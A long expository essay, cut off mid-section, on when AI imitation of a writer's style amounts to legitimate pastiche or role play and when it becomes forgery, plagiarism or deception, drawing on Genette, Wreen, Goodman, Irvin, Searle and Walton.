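# When an AI's imitation of a person's style is deceptive and when it is legitimate

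## Style, pastiche, forgery and plagiarism: what the words mean

Stylistic imitation means producing new writing or speech in a particular person's recognisable manner. People do this for reasons that range from school exercises to forgery for money. Language and voice models can now do it on request for almost anyone, given enough of that person's words or recordings. Often everyone involved knows the result is an imitation, but sometimes people believe the person really wrote or said it. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms that everyday speech uses loosely, and one example can illustrate most of them.

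Suppose a user asks a language model for a paragraph in the manner of Ernest Hemingway and gets this:

> The man came down to the café in the morning and the café was empty. He sat by the window where the light was good. The waiter brought the coffee and did not ask about the war. It was good coffee and it was hot. The man drank it slowly and looked at the road that went up to the pass, and he thought about the mule that had carried the mail there in winter, and then he did not think about it any more.

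Hemingway did not write the paragraph, but it has features of his *style*: the sentences are mostly short, "and" replaces nearly every other conjunction, and whatever is troubling the man is left unstated. A person's style is the recurring choices of word, rhythm, structure and tone by which readers can recognise their work, as distinct from any particular text. Some of those choices are too small for a reader to notice. *Beyond the surface*, a study of how well OpenAI's older model GPT-4o could imitate Hemingway and Mary Shelley, compared the imitations with the originals partly by their use of the thousand most frequent words, with words like "the" and "of" dominating the top of the list. Hemingway is the *target*, the real person whose style the paragraph borrows.

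### One paragraph, four audiences

The café paragraph can go to four different places without changing a comma.

The café paragraph could enter a parody contest. For eleven years, Harry's Bar & Grill in Century City, California, ran an International Imitation Hemingway Competition, which asked for "a really good page of really bad Hemingway", according to Publishers Weekly's notice of *The Best of Bad Hemingway*. One of the judges, writing in the Los Angeles Times in 1987, told would-be entrants to read a single Hemingway book, then try to be funny in his style for one typewritten page, with restraint. A runner-up that year had rain that fell "as it always had, downward and in little drops". The judge thought Hemingway himself couldn't have won because he wasn't funny enough. Nobody judging such a contest supposes that Hemingway wrote the entries. The judges might well assume that a human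 wrote the café paragraph, but they would be mistaken about the entrant, not about Hemingway.

A teacher might also print the paragraph under the heading "after Hemingway, by a language model" and ask the class to find the stylistic devices. The students wouldn't be deceived, because the heading identifies the paragraph as a model's imitation.

In the third setting, someone types the paragraph on old paper, and a dealer offers the sheet as a page from a rediscovered manuscript. The buyer believes that Hemingway wrote it. In the fourth, the user who asked for the paragraph puts it in a short story and sends the story to a magazine under their own name. The editor may find the style too close to Hemingway's but will assume the user wrote it.

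The contest entry and the classroom handout are both *pastiche*, a new work that openly imitates a target's style. *Homage* is imitation offered as a tribute, so a pastiche may or may not be homage. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics' *Fake* (2018) observes that an artist may copy a master as homage or as an exercise without producing a fake, and that whether an object is a fake depends on what its maker or user intends and what the audience knows about it. The same entry also uses "pastiche" for a forgery that imitates an artist's manner rather than a particular work. Literary scholars mostly use the word for openly acknowledged imitation, which is its meaning here. Copyright law uses the term in its own way, and French law explicitly allows pastiches.

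The rediscovered manuscript is a *forgery*, a work whose origin somebody misrepresents in order to deceive. Typically the forger passes off their own work as someone else's. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, finds this misrepresentation in every kind of artistic forgery, including those that copy no existing work. In the 1930s Han van Meegeren painted new pictures in Vermeer's manner, and experts accepted them as genuine Vermeers, even superior ones. A forger can also give a false history to a picture that someone else painted innocently. Michael Wreen's definition of forgery, which Irvin adopts, is therefore based on how someone represents the object and with what intent.

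Imitating a style is not enough to make something a forgery, as the classroom handout shows, and a forgery need not involve imitation at all. Nyqvist (2010) points out in *Double-Edged Imitation*, a history of literary pastiche, that a forger may exhibit the genuine work of a little-known writer as the work of a famous one. Nyqvist also describes a poem called "La Chasse spirituelle", which appeared in Paris in 1949 as the work of Arthur Rimbaud. Akakia-Viala and Nicolas Bataille admitted two days later that they had written it, but many readers, including the editor who had published it, went on believing it was Rimbaud's. Opinion shifted only as more critics decided that the poem was too awful to be his. Nyqvist suspects that the same lines would have been better received if they had been presented as a pastiche.

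The short story in the magazine editor's inbox belongs under *plagiarism*, passing off someone else's work as one's own. This reverses the typical forgery, in which a forger puts a famous name on words that person never wrote. The user has hidden the model's role from the editor, though the term fits a little awkwardly because a model may not be a "someone" with work to steal. The user has not plagiarised Hemingway, since none of the sentences are his and writers have always been free to sound like other writers.

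A false belief can also arise without anyone trying to deceive. If the teacher's handout loses its heading and turns up fifty years later among some old papers, an honest archivist might attribute it to Hemingway. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics allows for accidental fakes, in which an innocent copy is wrongly attributed. These matter more than they used to, because text from a language model is separated from the request that produced it whenever somebody copies it out of the chat window. A person who then reads the text without having seen the request is a *downstream reader*.

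### Genette's grid

In *Palimpsests* (1982, English translation 1997), the French literary theorist Gérard Genette charted these practices and several related ones, separating works that transform a particular text from works that imitate a style. He classed parody as transformation because it reworks an existing text, as when a famous poem is put almost word for word into a ridiculous new context. The café paragraph is an imitation because it isn't based on any one text by Hemingway.

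Genette then divides imitations by mood. A playful imitation, meant mainly to entertain, is a pastiche. A satirical one, which ridicules the style it borrows, is a *charge*, or "caricature" in the English translation. A serious imitation is a forgery. Under this scheme, the rain falling downward in little drops is pastiche or caricature, depending on how unkind the reader thinks it is, and "parody contest" is strictly the wrong name for the event. Ordinary usage is looser. Daniel Sangsue shares Genette's narrow sense of parody but acknowledges a wider one that includes pastiche and all mocking imitations. Genette himself devoted a chapter to the difficulty of telling the moods apart.

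A bigger problem with the third box, as Nyqvist objects, is that if every serious imitation is a forgery, no serious imitation can be honest. Yet some are. A. S. Byatt wrote verse in the manner of Emily Dickinson in which Nyqvist finds no mockery of Dickinson or anyone else, and Byatt's readers know who wrote it. The objection seems right, and it matters for language models because much of what people want from them is serious and honest imitation, such as a letter for a historical novel or a practice passage for students. How a text treats its target can be judged from its mood, but whether it will fool anyone cannot, and a humorous imitation can also be a forgery.

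A second idea of Genette's is more useful. Writers of pastiche normally tell readers that they are imitating someone, and Genette treats this notice as a contract between writer and reader: "this is a text where X imitates Y". The earliest known literary pastiche, in the 1690 edition of *Les Caractères*, gave unusually thorough notice. Jean de La Bruyère introduced a passage in Michel de Montaigne's voice with the words "Montaigne would say", set it in italics with old-fashioned spelling, and added a note explaining that it imitated Montaigne. (Some later editors dropped the note, and some put the passage in quotation marks, as if Montaigne had written it.) Without such a contract, Nyqvist writes, a pastiche risks becoming a forgery. When a user asks a model for a paragraph in Hemingway's manner, the request serves as the contract for the user, but a downstream reader gets the paragraph without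 it.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The manuscript dealer has several ways to make a buyer believe that Hemingway wrote the café paragraph, and only one involves a lie.

On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending them to believe it is true. So the dealer who says "Hemingway wrote this" is lying, even if the buyer isn't fooled. A statement that explicitly and falsely names someone as a work's author is a *false attribution*. Novelists and actors often make untrue statements, but ordinarily they aren't lying, because they don't intend anyone to believe them. A novelist who did intend readers to take an invented tale for a true story in disguise would be lying on this definition, although philosophers who think that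 lying requires a genuine assertion would disagree.

Now suppose the dealer says only, "This came out of a trunk with some of Hemingway's letters." The statement is true, because the dealer put the sheet in the trunk the night before, but the buyer concludes that Hemingway wrote it. To *mislead* in this way is to cause a false belief by suggestion, without saying anything false. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary, who went on a date with Valentino the night before, answers truthfully that he has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks.

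The philosopher H. P. Grice explained how a true sentence can do this. People often mean more than they literally say, and listeners work out the rest from the setting and from the assumption that the speaker is answering the question. Grice called this indirect meaning *implicature*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so, and Alan understands her. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him. She could have cancelled the suggestion by adding that she might be able to leave early. The dealer could cancel his just as easily by adding "but I don't think he wrote it", though he has a financial reason not to.

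*Deceiving* is wider than either. In its traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, so a dealer whose buyer doesn't believe him has lied but has only tried to deceive. Deceiving also doesn't require a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of wearing a wedding ring when one isn't married and of packing a bag, as though leaving on holiday, to catch a thief. A dealer who silently leaves the typescript in an archive box for a scholar to find deceives the scholar in the same way. People can also deceive someone they aren't addressing, such as an eavesdropper they know is listening.

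The typescript in the box carries *implied authorship*, the suggestion that the target wrote or said the words, whether it comes from context, presentation or the imitation itself. This is not strictly an implicature, because Grice kept that term for things a speaker means by saying something else. One of the main disputes is how much the imitation alone can suggest the target's authorship, without a trunk or old paper.

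### How a model picks up a style

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and adds one of the likelier ones to the end. The probabilities come from the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Someone who wants a model to write like Hemingway can therefore change either the text so far or the weights.

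*Prompting* changes the text that the model continues. For a famous author, a name may be enough, because the training data included the author's books or a great deal of writing about them. For an unknown person, the user has to supply samples. One prompt in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of how well models imitate ordinary people's writing, gives the model one or more pieces by the person, the opening words of another piece, and a summary of what the rest should cover. The instructions are to "analyze the author's style, tone, and voice" and continue the new piece. In *Beyond the surface*, samples brought GPT-4o's imitations closer to Hemingway and Shelley, though much of the result still resembled the model's ordinary prose.

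*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights by training it further on the target's own works. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose fifty acclaimed authors and prompted three commercial models with instructions and examples. Then, for thirty of the authors, they fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works. The median cost per author, including generating 100,000 words of raw text, was $81. For authors such as Han Kang, who writes in Korean, they used a single translator's versions to keep the voice consistent, so the "author's style" the model learned was partly the translator's. A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), calls the process "style extraction" and notes that copyright law does not protect style as such.

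Either way, the model usually produces new text rather than looking up a passage and altering it. In training, it learned which words tend to follow which in the author's prose, and it applies those patterns to whatever subject the user sets. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, each excerpt had to follow a detailed specification of its content, and they describe the fine-tuned output as non-verbatim. A model can write a sentence Hemingway might have used about a mule that carried the mail, even if he never wrote about one.

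This tendency has exceptions, because models can memorise passages that appeared often in their training data. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), on an open-weight model from Nous Research, describes a test in which the developers asked several models to write in an author's style. Certain closed models returned near-verbatim paraphrases of existing texts. Such output is closer to copying than to pastiche, and a user who signs it may be plagiarising the imitated author.

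### Four views of where the line falls

There are four competing views about when imitation in a new text becomes deceptive or otherwise wrong. The first is that an imitation deceives only when somebody falsely states who made it, so the café paragraph isn't deceptive until the dealer lies about who wrote it. The second is that writing as someone else is a performance, like an actor's, and makes no sincere claim as long as the audience understands that it is a performance. The third is that an imitation close enough to pass for the real thing already suggests that the target wrote it, whatever anyone says or doesn't say. The fourth is about consent rather than deception, since people who didn't agree to be imitated may have a complaint about the use of their voice or manner even when nobody is fooled.

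## The view that only a false attribution deceives

The simplest of the four views is that imitating a style deceives nobody unless someone gives a false account of where the words came from. Its defenders hold that a style belongs to no one and that writing in it isn't a claim about who wrote the text.

Much of the history of art supports this view. Artists have always borrowed from the styles of other times and places, and Irvin cites the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim's point that they can't entirely avoid it. Some borrow as commentary, as the Moscow-born artists Komar and Melamid did when they used past styles to make statements about art and its institutions. If borrowing a style meant claiming to be its owner, they would be impostors, and so would nearly everyone who has learned to paint or write.

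The effort forgers put into faking paperwork is further evidence. In one case that Irvin mentions, a forger's accomplice bound false pages into old exhibition catalogues in a prominent art library, so that anyone who checked the paintings' history would find it confirmed. If a convincing style were enough to persuade buyers that a particular artist had painted a picture, the false pages would have been unnecessary.

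In *Ways of Worldmaking*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman draws a distinction that is useful to this view. He counts features of a work as stylistic only if they connect it with one artist, period or school rather than another, and so help answer the questions "who? when? where?" A style is therefore a signature in a metaphorical sense, but "a literal signature is no feature of style", and neither is a label or a catalogue entry. Someone can thus reproduce all of Hemingway's style without naming Hemingway as the author. But the metaphor is also a little awkward for the view's defenders, because if style helps readers identify who wrote a work, an imitated style may lead them to the wrong person.

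### Forging a history

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Goodman defined a forgery as an object "falsely purporting to have the history of production" that an original must have, as quoted in *Copies, Replicas, and Counterfeits of Artworks and Artefacts* (Carrara and Soavi, 2010). A history of production covers who made the object, when and how. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt self-portrait, offered as the original, is a forgery because Rembrandt did not paint it.

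In some arts, though, copying doesn't produce forgeries. Goodman called painting *autographic*, meaning that with a painting "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". Etching is autographic too, though one etching can have many impressions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* gives the example of a Rembrandt self-portrait, whose genuine impressions are those that come from the plate Rembrandt used. Literature and most written music, by contrast, are *allographic*. They have a notation, so anyone can check letter by letter whether two texts match, without knowing where either came from. Someone who types out all of *The Sun Also Rises* has made a genuine copy of the novel, even if it is a pirated one.

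Some philosophers think Goodman drew this line in the wrong place. *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* describes someone who happens to write a book identical, word for word, to Paul Auster's *The New York Trilogy*, makes it look like the original 1987 edition and gives it to a friend as Auster's. The friend could reasonably object that this isn't Auster's book, and if so, a word-for-word duplicate of a literary work can be a forgery. The dispute matters little for language models, which mostly write new sentences, because both sides can agree that people forge new texts by putting the wrong author's name on them. Goodman accepted that some compositions falsely purport to be Haydn's.

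The philosopher Jerrold Levinson calls a new work with a false author an "inventive" forgery, and a work that pretends to be a particular existing one a "referential" forgery. *Composing Authority in Six Forged “Haydn” Sonatas* (Reece, 2018) describes six inventive forgeries that the musicologist H. C. Robbins Landon announced to the London press in December 1993 as lost sonatas by Haydn. Landon had a photocopy of what looked like an old copyist's manuscript. From about 1765 Haydn had written the opening bars of his compositions in a catalogue, partly to stop copyists and publishers from putting his name on other people's music. Seven early sonatas survived only as these openings, none longer than four bars, and each of the six works began with one of them. This seemed to be excellent evidence that the sonatas were Haydn's, but within weeks it was apparent that everything after the openings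 was modern.

An accurate copy of those scores is a genuine copy of six sonatas, though Haydn did not write them. Similarly, retyping the café paragraph produces a genuine copy of that paragraph, but the dealer can turn it into a fake Hemingway by claiming Hemingway wrote it.

### Wreen's conditions

Goodman's definition has a gap, which Carrara and Soavi illustrate with a critic who honestly credits a Giotto fresco to Cimabue. The critic has given the fresco a false history, but nobody would call it a forgery. The philosopher Michael Wreen's later definition deals with this case. He defines a "forged XY", where X is a source, such as Vermeer or seventeenth-century Holland, and Y is a kind of thing, such as a painting. When the dealer sells the typescript, X is Hemingway and Y is a manuscript page.

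First, the object must not be a genuine XY, though no genuine ones need to exist. *Philosophy of Art Forgeries* (Negrich, 2011) describes Thomas Chatterton as one of the youngest forgers on record. In the 1760s he began to produce manuscripts that he attributed to Rowley, a fifteenth-century priest who had never existed. The person whose work is forged can also be a forger. According to *Forging Artistic Value* (Hyde, 2024), Van Meegeren's own pictures rose in price once he was notorious, and other people then forged them, most notably his son Jacques.

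Negrich adds that artists can forge their own work. If Renoir had sold his later copies of his paintings as the originals, the buyers would have owned real Renoirs but not the Renoirs they had paid for. Similarly, a novelist who has a fine-tuned model write their next book and then signs it would be using their own name but misrepresenting how the book was written.

Next, somebody must represent the object as a genuine XY. Wreen doesn't require that it resemble one. To show why, he imagines a world with sculptors but no painters, where a genius named Ginus announces a new art, painting, and shuts himself in his studio to make the first picture. Kidnappers take him away, and a second artist, Linus, paints a picture and makes sure that everyone credits it to Ginus. The world's first painting is then a forgery, though it copies no picture and imitates no style.

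Finally, the person who represents the object this way must intend to deceive. In Wreen's example, a student who copies the masters to learn technique is not a forger, but becomes one by trying to pass the copies off as real Renoirs. This condition excuses the critic who confused Giotto with Cimabue. When a model writes the imitation, it is harder to say whether deception always requires such an intention.

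Under these conditions, imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for forgery, since Linus forges without imitating and the student imitates without forging. This clear separation supports the first view. Wreen also allows that a forger need not have made the object, so a rock carved by the wind could serve as a forged sculpture by David Smith. Negrich disagrees and would call the rock only a "deceptive fake", because nobody made it in order to deceive. The same disagreement would arise over a paragraph that a model wrote for an honest user and that someone else later sold as Hemingway's, but both philosophers would place the deception in the sale.

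The weak point in Wreen's definition is the word "represented", which Carrara and Soavi call obscure, with some justification. Saying "this is a Vermeer" represents a picture as a Vermeer, and hanging it in a room full of Vermeers presumably does too. The definition doesn't settle whether painting it in Vermeer's manner already goes some way toward representing it as one.

### "Van Meegeren, after Vermeer"

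*Supper at Emmaus* (1937) easily meets all of Wreen's conditions, and it is a useful test because Van Meegeren combined Vermeer's manner with a false history. The painting was a new composition showing Christ at table with the disciples. The art historian Abraham Bredius declared it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft" and found a depth of feeling in it that no other Vermeer could match.

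If Van Meegeren had signed the same canvas "Van Meegeren, after Vermeer" and sold it under that description, it would have looked just as much like a Vermeer. But nobody would have been representing it as one, and a buyer who paid a Vermeer price would have had only themselves to blame. Critics would have written about a modern painter with an old-fashioned manner. They might also have noticed in 1937 the flaws they noticed after the exposure, including flaccid hands and light from inconsistent sources.

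Irvin (2005), in *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, describes how Elaine Sturtevant, from the 1960s, reproduced works by her contemporaries "as exactly as possible". Andy Warhol once lent her his own silkscreens for the purpose. Artists who work this way acknowledge that they are copying, often by naming the original artist in the title, and Irvin finds no attempt to deceive. This is strong evidence for the first view. If resemblance were what deceived people, Sturtevant's near-duplicates should be more deceptive than *Supper at Emmaus*, which doesn't closely match any particular Vermeer.

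Marcel Proust did the literary equivalent in 1908, when *Le Figaro* printed a series of his pastiches about Henri Lemoine, a swindler who had claimed he could manufacture diamonds. Proust told the story in the manner of Balzac, Flaubert, Michelet and others, and signed the pieces with his own name. In the collected version of 1919, one piece has a heading that names Gustave Flaubert as the author. Another is written as a review of Flaubert's supposed novel by the critic Sainte-Beuve, who by then had been dead for fifty years.

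The attribution "by Gustave Flaubert" is literally false, but Proust's name was on the book, so any reader could tell it was a joke. The view therefore needs a small qualification, that a false statement about authorship deceives only when the audience is supposed to believe it. An honest signature elsewhere on the work can show that they aren't.

### What is wrong with a forgery

If the trouble with *Supper at Emmaus* was what people had been told about it, there may have been nothing wrong with the picture. Alfred Lessing's *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) argues roughly this, concluding that "pure aesthetics cannot explain forgery". Formalists of the time held that a picture's beauty depended on how it looked, which didn't change when people learned who had painted it. On this view, critics who praised the picture as a Vermeer and dismissed it as a Van Meegeren had either misjudged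 it or been admiring a name. Van Meegeren is supposed to have wanted to trap his critics this way.

In Lessing's view, the picture did lack originality. Vermeer's technique was an achievement in the seventeenth century, but repeating it three hundred years later added nothing to the history of art. Lessing thought the fault lay in this gap between a work's style and its date.

Irvin shows that a gap between a work's style and its date can't be what makes it a forgery. If Georges Braque had credited his Cubist paintings to Picasso to get a better price, the style would have suited the date, but the paintings would still have been forgeries. Komar and Melamid's work has such a gap but isn't forgery. The difference between the cases is the attribution, so this objection to Lessing supports the first view. In *Artistic Crimes*, Denis Dutton argues instead that a forgery misrepresents what its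 maker achieved.

Irvin mainly objects that all these philosophers look for the harm inside the forged work, when much of it occurs elsewhere. People learn to appreciate art partly by trust. Someone who admires Vermeer will assume that an unfamiliar feature of a Vermeer is there for a good reason, look at it patiently, and may come to value it and look for it in other pictures. A forger exploits this trust. The figures in *Supper at Emmaus* have deep-set, hollowed eyes, which Irvin finds more typical of celebrity photographs from the 1930s than of Vermeer's portraits. Until the forgery was exposed, viewers took those eyes for Vermeer's work. They probably also liked the picture better for them, since the look was in fashion and nobody recognized it as a fashion.

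Van Meegeren forged Vermeer, Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch, so the three painters seemed to share traits that were really his. Scholars had already used the forgeries to interpret genuine paintings, so removing them from the walls did not repair the damage.

Any version of the first view on which a false attribution wrongs only the buyer needs serious correction, since anyone who cares about Vermeer loses something. But the view's main claim still holds, because the damage depends on the false name. Had the picture been signed "after Vermeer", viewers would have known from the start whose idea the eyes were. Known forgeries can even improve people's judgement. Goodman pointed out that someone who knows which of two similar pictures is the fake has a reason to look harder for the difference, and may learn to see it.

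### Imitations in a living writer's work

Irvin's argument also applies to prose, with little adjustment. GPT-4o's usual habits, which showed through its imitations of Hemingway and Shelley, are the equivalent of the hollowed eyes. If readers mistake unlabelled imitations for a novelist's work, they will attribute the model's habits to the novelist, such as a frequently used word or a tendency towards neat endings. A critic might then start to see the same tendency in the genuine books.

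Better imitation would change the damage but might not reduce it. Irvin observes that a skilful forgery is likely to go undetected for longer, although it may mislead people less because it contains fewer of the forger's own traits. The fine-tuned models that Chakrabarty and colleagues built would presumably produce skilful forgeries. They were also cheap enough for a forger with a modest budget to produce more books than the real author had.

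People have sold AI-generated books on Amazon under the name of Jane Friedman, an author who writes about the publishing business. Justin Hughes, who teaches intellectual property law at Loyola Law School, called such books "the prose equivalent of deep fakes" in remarks to the Daily Beast that Loyola Marymount University republished. On the first view, these books are clearly deceptive because they carry Friedman's name and she didn't write them, and they would be deceptive even if the prose sounded nothing like hers. Someone who bought one and found it worthless would also have a mistaken reason to avoid her real books. This is a commercial form of Irvin's harm, since it could reduce the sales of an author who is still trying to earn a living.

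Hughes saw three kinds of wrong in the practice: deception of consumers, economic unfairness, and "a kind of invasion and violence toward the author". The false name explains the deception and much of the unfairness. It may not explain all of the invasion, since a person might object to being imitated even by someone who gave full credit.

Living writers face another risk that Vermeer did not. Irvin's 2005 paper imagines a forger who predicts what a living artist will make next and sells it as the artist's work before the artist has made it. Irvin's forger might study the victim's life and ideas, or simply feed data about the victim into "a sophisticated software algorithm". As far as Irvin knew, nobody had ever done this. A model fine-tuned on a novelist's complete works is a reasonable first attempt at such an algorithm, at least for style. A successful forgery of this kind would distort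 readers' judgement of a book that didn't exist yet. When the real book appeared, the novelist would seem to be repeating an old idea.

### When nobody names an author

In all of these deceptions, somebody gave a false name. The dealer who silently leaves the typescript in an archive box among Hemingway's papers gives no name, but the scholar who finds it and publishes it as Hemingway's has still been deceived. Deception therefore doesn't require an explicit false attribution.

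Defenders of the view reply that people can also attribute a text through its context. The box has Hemingway's name on it, and anyone who slips a page inside is using that name just as if they had written it on the page. *Art, Authenticity in* (Levinson, 1996) allows for this by defining an authentic work as one with the history it "is represented as having or gives the impression of having". Similarly, if a social media account posts a sentence by Hemingway every morning, and one day posts a line from the café paragraph without comment, followers will take the line for Hemingway's. The owner couldn't defend the post by pointing out that it didn't mention Hemingway.

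This reply seems right. People often indicate who made something by where they put it, and a view that ignored this would excuse any forger who never stated a false attribution. If so, a work's context or presentation can deceive by implying a false author.

However, this reply removes much of the view's appeal, which was that anyone could check whether a person had said something false about who wrote a text. Now someone has to judge what an audience would gather from the setting, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

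It also becomes harder to treat style as irrelevant. If the dealer had planted a page in the manner of Henry James, the scholar would have wondered why it was there. The scholar thought of Hemingway because of the box, and the style removed any doubt. Defenders can answer that style only supports an attribution that the context has already made. A reader who finds the same sheet on a park bench, with no sign of where it came from, may think of Hemingway but ought to think also of students, parodists and language models. This answer works well for a typed page in a much-imitated style, but less well for a familiar voice on the telephone, which may be the listener's only clue to who is calling.

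When the archivist finds the teacher's handout with its heading missing, there is no forger, and the context is misleading only by accident. Defenders of the first view can consistently call this an honest mistake, like the critic's over Giotto and Cimabue. But the harm Irvin describes doesn't depend on a forger. Scholars who believe that Hemingway wrote the paragraph will misread him in the same ways whether a dealer planted it or a teacher's handout lost its heading. If all that matters is whether somebody gave a false account of the paragraph's origin, the teacher did nothing wrong and has no particular reason to print the credit where it can't get lost.

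## The view that writing as someone else is a performance

Suppose a user asks a model to answer as Hemingway would, and then asks what he did in the First World War. The model writes, "I drove an ambulance in Italy. The roads were bad and the coffee was good, and later they gave me a medal." If the model is speaking for itself, this is false, because "I" refers to the model, which never drove an ambulance. The café paragraph contained no such claim because it borrowed a style without anyone in it saying "I".

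Defenders of the performance view reply that nobody has claimed to be Hemingway. The user asked for the imitation and knows that a model is producing the words, so the "I" belongs to a part, as an actor's does. Nobody has asserted anything, so a rule against false assertion doesn't apply. The performance view also explains Proust's joke heading "by Gustave Flaubert" without the special qualification that the false-attribution view needed, because readers knew that Proust was playing Flaubert.

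### Pretending to assert

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of how a person can write false sentences without lying. *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975) compares a New York Times news report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916. Both writers use words with their ordinary meanings, but only the reporter is making an assertion. The reporter is therefore committed to the truth of the statement, must believe it, and must be able to give evidence for it. The statement also shouldn't be something that writer and reader both obviously know already.

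A reporter who breaks these rules may be mistaken, careless or lying. Those criticisms don't apply to Murdoch, even if no such officer ever stood in a garden near Dublin.

Searle argues that Murdoch is pretending to make assertions. He rejects the idea that storytelling is a separate kind of speech act, alongside asserting and promising, because what a sentence does depends on what it means. If sentences in novels did something quite different, they would have to mean something different, and readers would need to learn the language all over again. Novelists pretend in the same sense as someone who plays Richard Nixon in a game of charades, who isn't deceiving anyone, unlike someone who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service.

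Pretending to do one thing usually involves really doing another. A person pretends to hit someone by swinging an arm, and a novelist pretends to assert things by writing sentences. A sincere writer could use the same sentences, so Searle concludes that no feature of a text can identify it as fiction. Its status depends on the author's intentions and on conventions, understood by readers, that suspend the usual commitments of assertion. He says that fiction would seem like lying to someone who didn't know these conventions.

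In a first-person story, the author also pretends to be the narrator. When Arthur Conan Doyle writes as Dr Watson, he pretends to be Watson making assertions about Sherlock Holmes. The ambulance answer has the same structure, except that Hemingway was a real person. The charades example suggests that this difference doesn't affect whether anyone is deceived, since Nixon was real too.

But pretence doesn't excuse everything in a work of fiction. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. If Holmes and Watson take a geographically impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington Station, Conan Doyle has blundered. Searle also treats Tolstoy's remark about happy families, at the start of *Anna Karenina*, as a genuine assertion within a novel. If a teacher uses the imitation Hemingway in a history lesson, the pupils will know that Hemingway isn't talking,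 but they will reasonably expect it to be true that he drove an ambulance. If the model had said he fought in the trenches with a rifle, role play would be a poor excuse for the error.

### Stumps and bears

Searle's account requires an author who intends to pretend. This makes it hard to apply to text from a language model, since philosophers disagree about whether models intend anything. Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) offers an account of fiction that doesn't require such an author.

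Walton starts from children's games. Two children in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. Walton calls the stumps *props* and the agreement a *principle of generation*, a rule that determines what is true in the game from facts about the props. If there is a stump behind a bush where neither child has looked, then in the game there is a bear behind the bush, so the children can be wrong about what is true in their own game.

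Novels, plays and pictures are props for more elaborate games of make-believe. The wording of the Holmes stories makes clear that readers should imagine a doctor telling them about his friend, and a reader who imagines some other narrator has misread the stories. Similarly, the user can treat the ambulance answer as a prop and imagine that Hemingway is talking.

For Walton, a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop of this kind, whether or not an author pretended anything. He imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears. People who knew nobody had written the story could still enjoy it, but they would have no reason to believe cracks that spelled out news of a volcanic eruption. A model's output isn't an accident like the cracks, but the example shows that an audience can play along with a text without first deciding what, if anything, its producer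 meant.

A drawback of this solution is that, as Walton allows, a text can have different functions for different groups. The Greek myths, for example, may be fiction for modern readers though they weren't for the ancient Greeks. Likewise, the ambulance answer can be make-believe for the user who requested it and testimony for a cousin who receives a screenshot of the same words headed "Hemingway on the war".

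### Speeches for other people

Students in Greek and Roman schools also practised writing as someone else. In an exercise called *ethopoeia*, or character-making, they composed the speech a particular person would have given in a particular situation, using words that suited the speaker's age, rank and circumstances. Aelius Theon's handbook, probably from the first century AD, suggests the Persian king Cyrus marching against the Massagetae, or the commander Datis facing his king after losing the battle of Marathon. Some subjects were mythical. Aphthonius, a fourth-century teacher, wrote a model speech for Niobe over the bodies of her children.

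Augustine recalls in the *Confessions* that his teachers made him put an angry speech by the goddess Juno into prose, and that the boy who best matched the anger to the character's dignity won applause. He came to think the exercise wasted his talents, but he doesn't suggest that any of the boys had deceived the others. Everyone in the room knew the assignment. A prompt that names a person, describes an occasion and asks an AI for a speech in character is much the same assignment.

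Historians found it harder to justify writing in other people's voices, because their readers wanted to know what had happened. Thucydides' *History* of the war between Athens and Sparta contains many long speeches. He had heard some of them himself and learned of others secondhand, and nobody could remember them word for word. He explains that his habit was to "make the speakers say what was in my opinion demanded of them", while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what they had said.

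The most famous result is Pericles' speech for the Athenian war dead in the winter of 431/30 BC. According to *The Historical Context of Thucydides' Funeral Oration* (2000), scholars agree that Thucydides framed it in his own words, but how closely it matches what Pericles said is unknown. The speech contains subtle allusions to the plague that Thucydides describes next, which Pericles could hardly have foreseen.

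The funeral speech that Thucydides attributes to Pericles is partly sincere and partly performed. Thucydides asserts that Pericles said roughly this, and he performs the wording. He is honest about it because he tells his readers which part is which. But he tells them in the first book and the speech is in the second, so an anthology that prints the speech alone, under Pericles' name, leaves out the explanation that made it honest.

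### "Timothy to the Church"

Ancient writers also issued whole works under other people's names, which scholars call *pseudepigraphy*. Whether this too was a performance matters a good deal to Christians, because several letters in the New Testament may have been written this way.

Some scholars regard writing as someone else as an accepted literary practice. Hindy Najman sees writing in the name of a founding figure as a way of restoring and continuing that figure's teaching, and Irene Peirano Garrison treats the Roman literary fake as a type of writing with its own rules. Ancient schooling seems to support this view, since every educated person had spent years composing speeches in other people's voices. If readers knew the convention, a letter written in an apostle's name was closer to a performance than to an attempt to deceive them.

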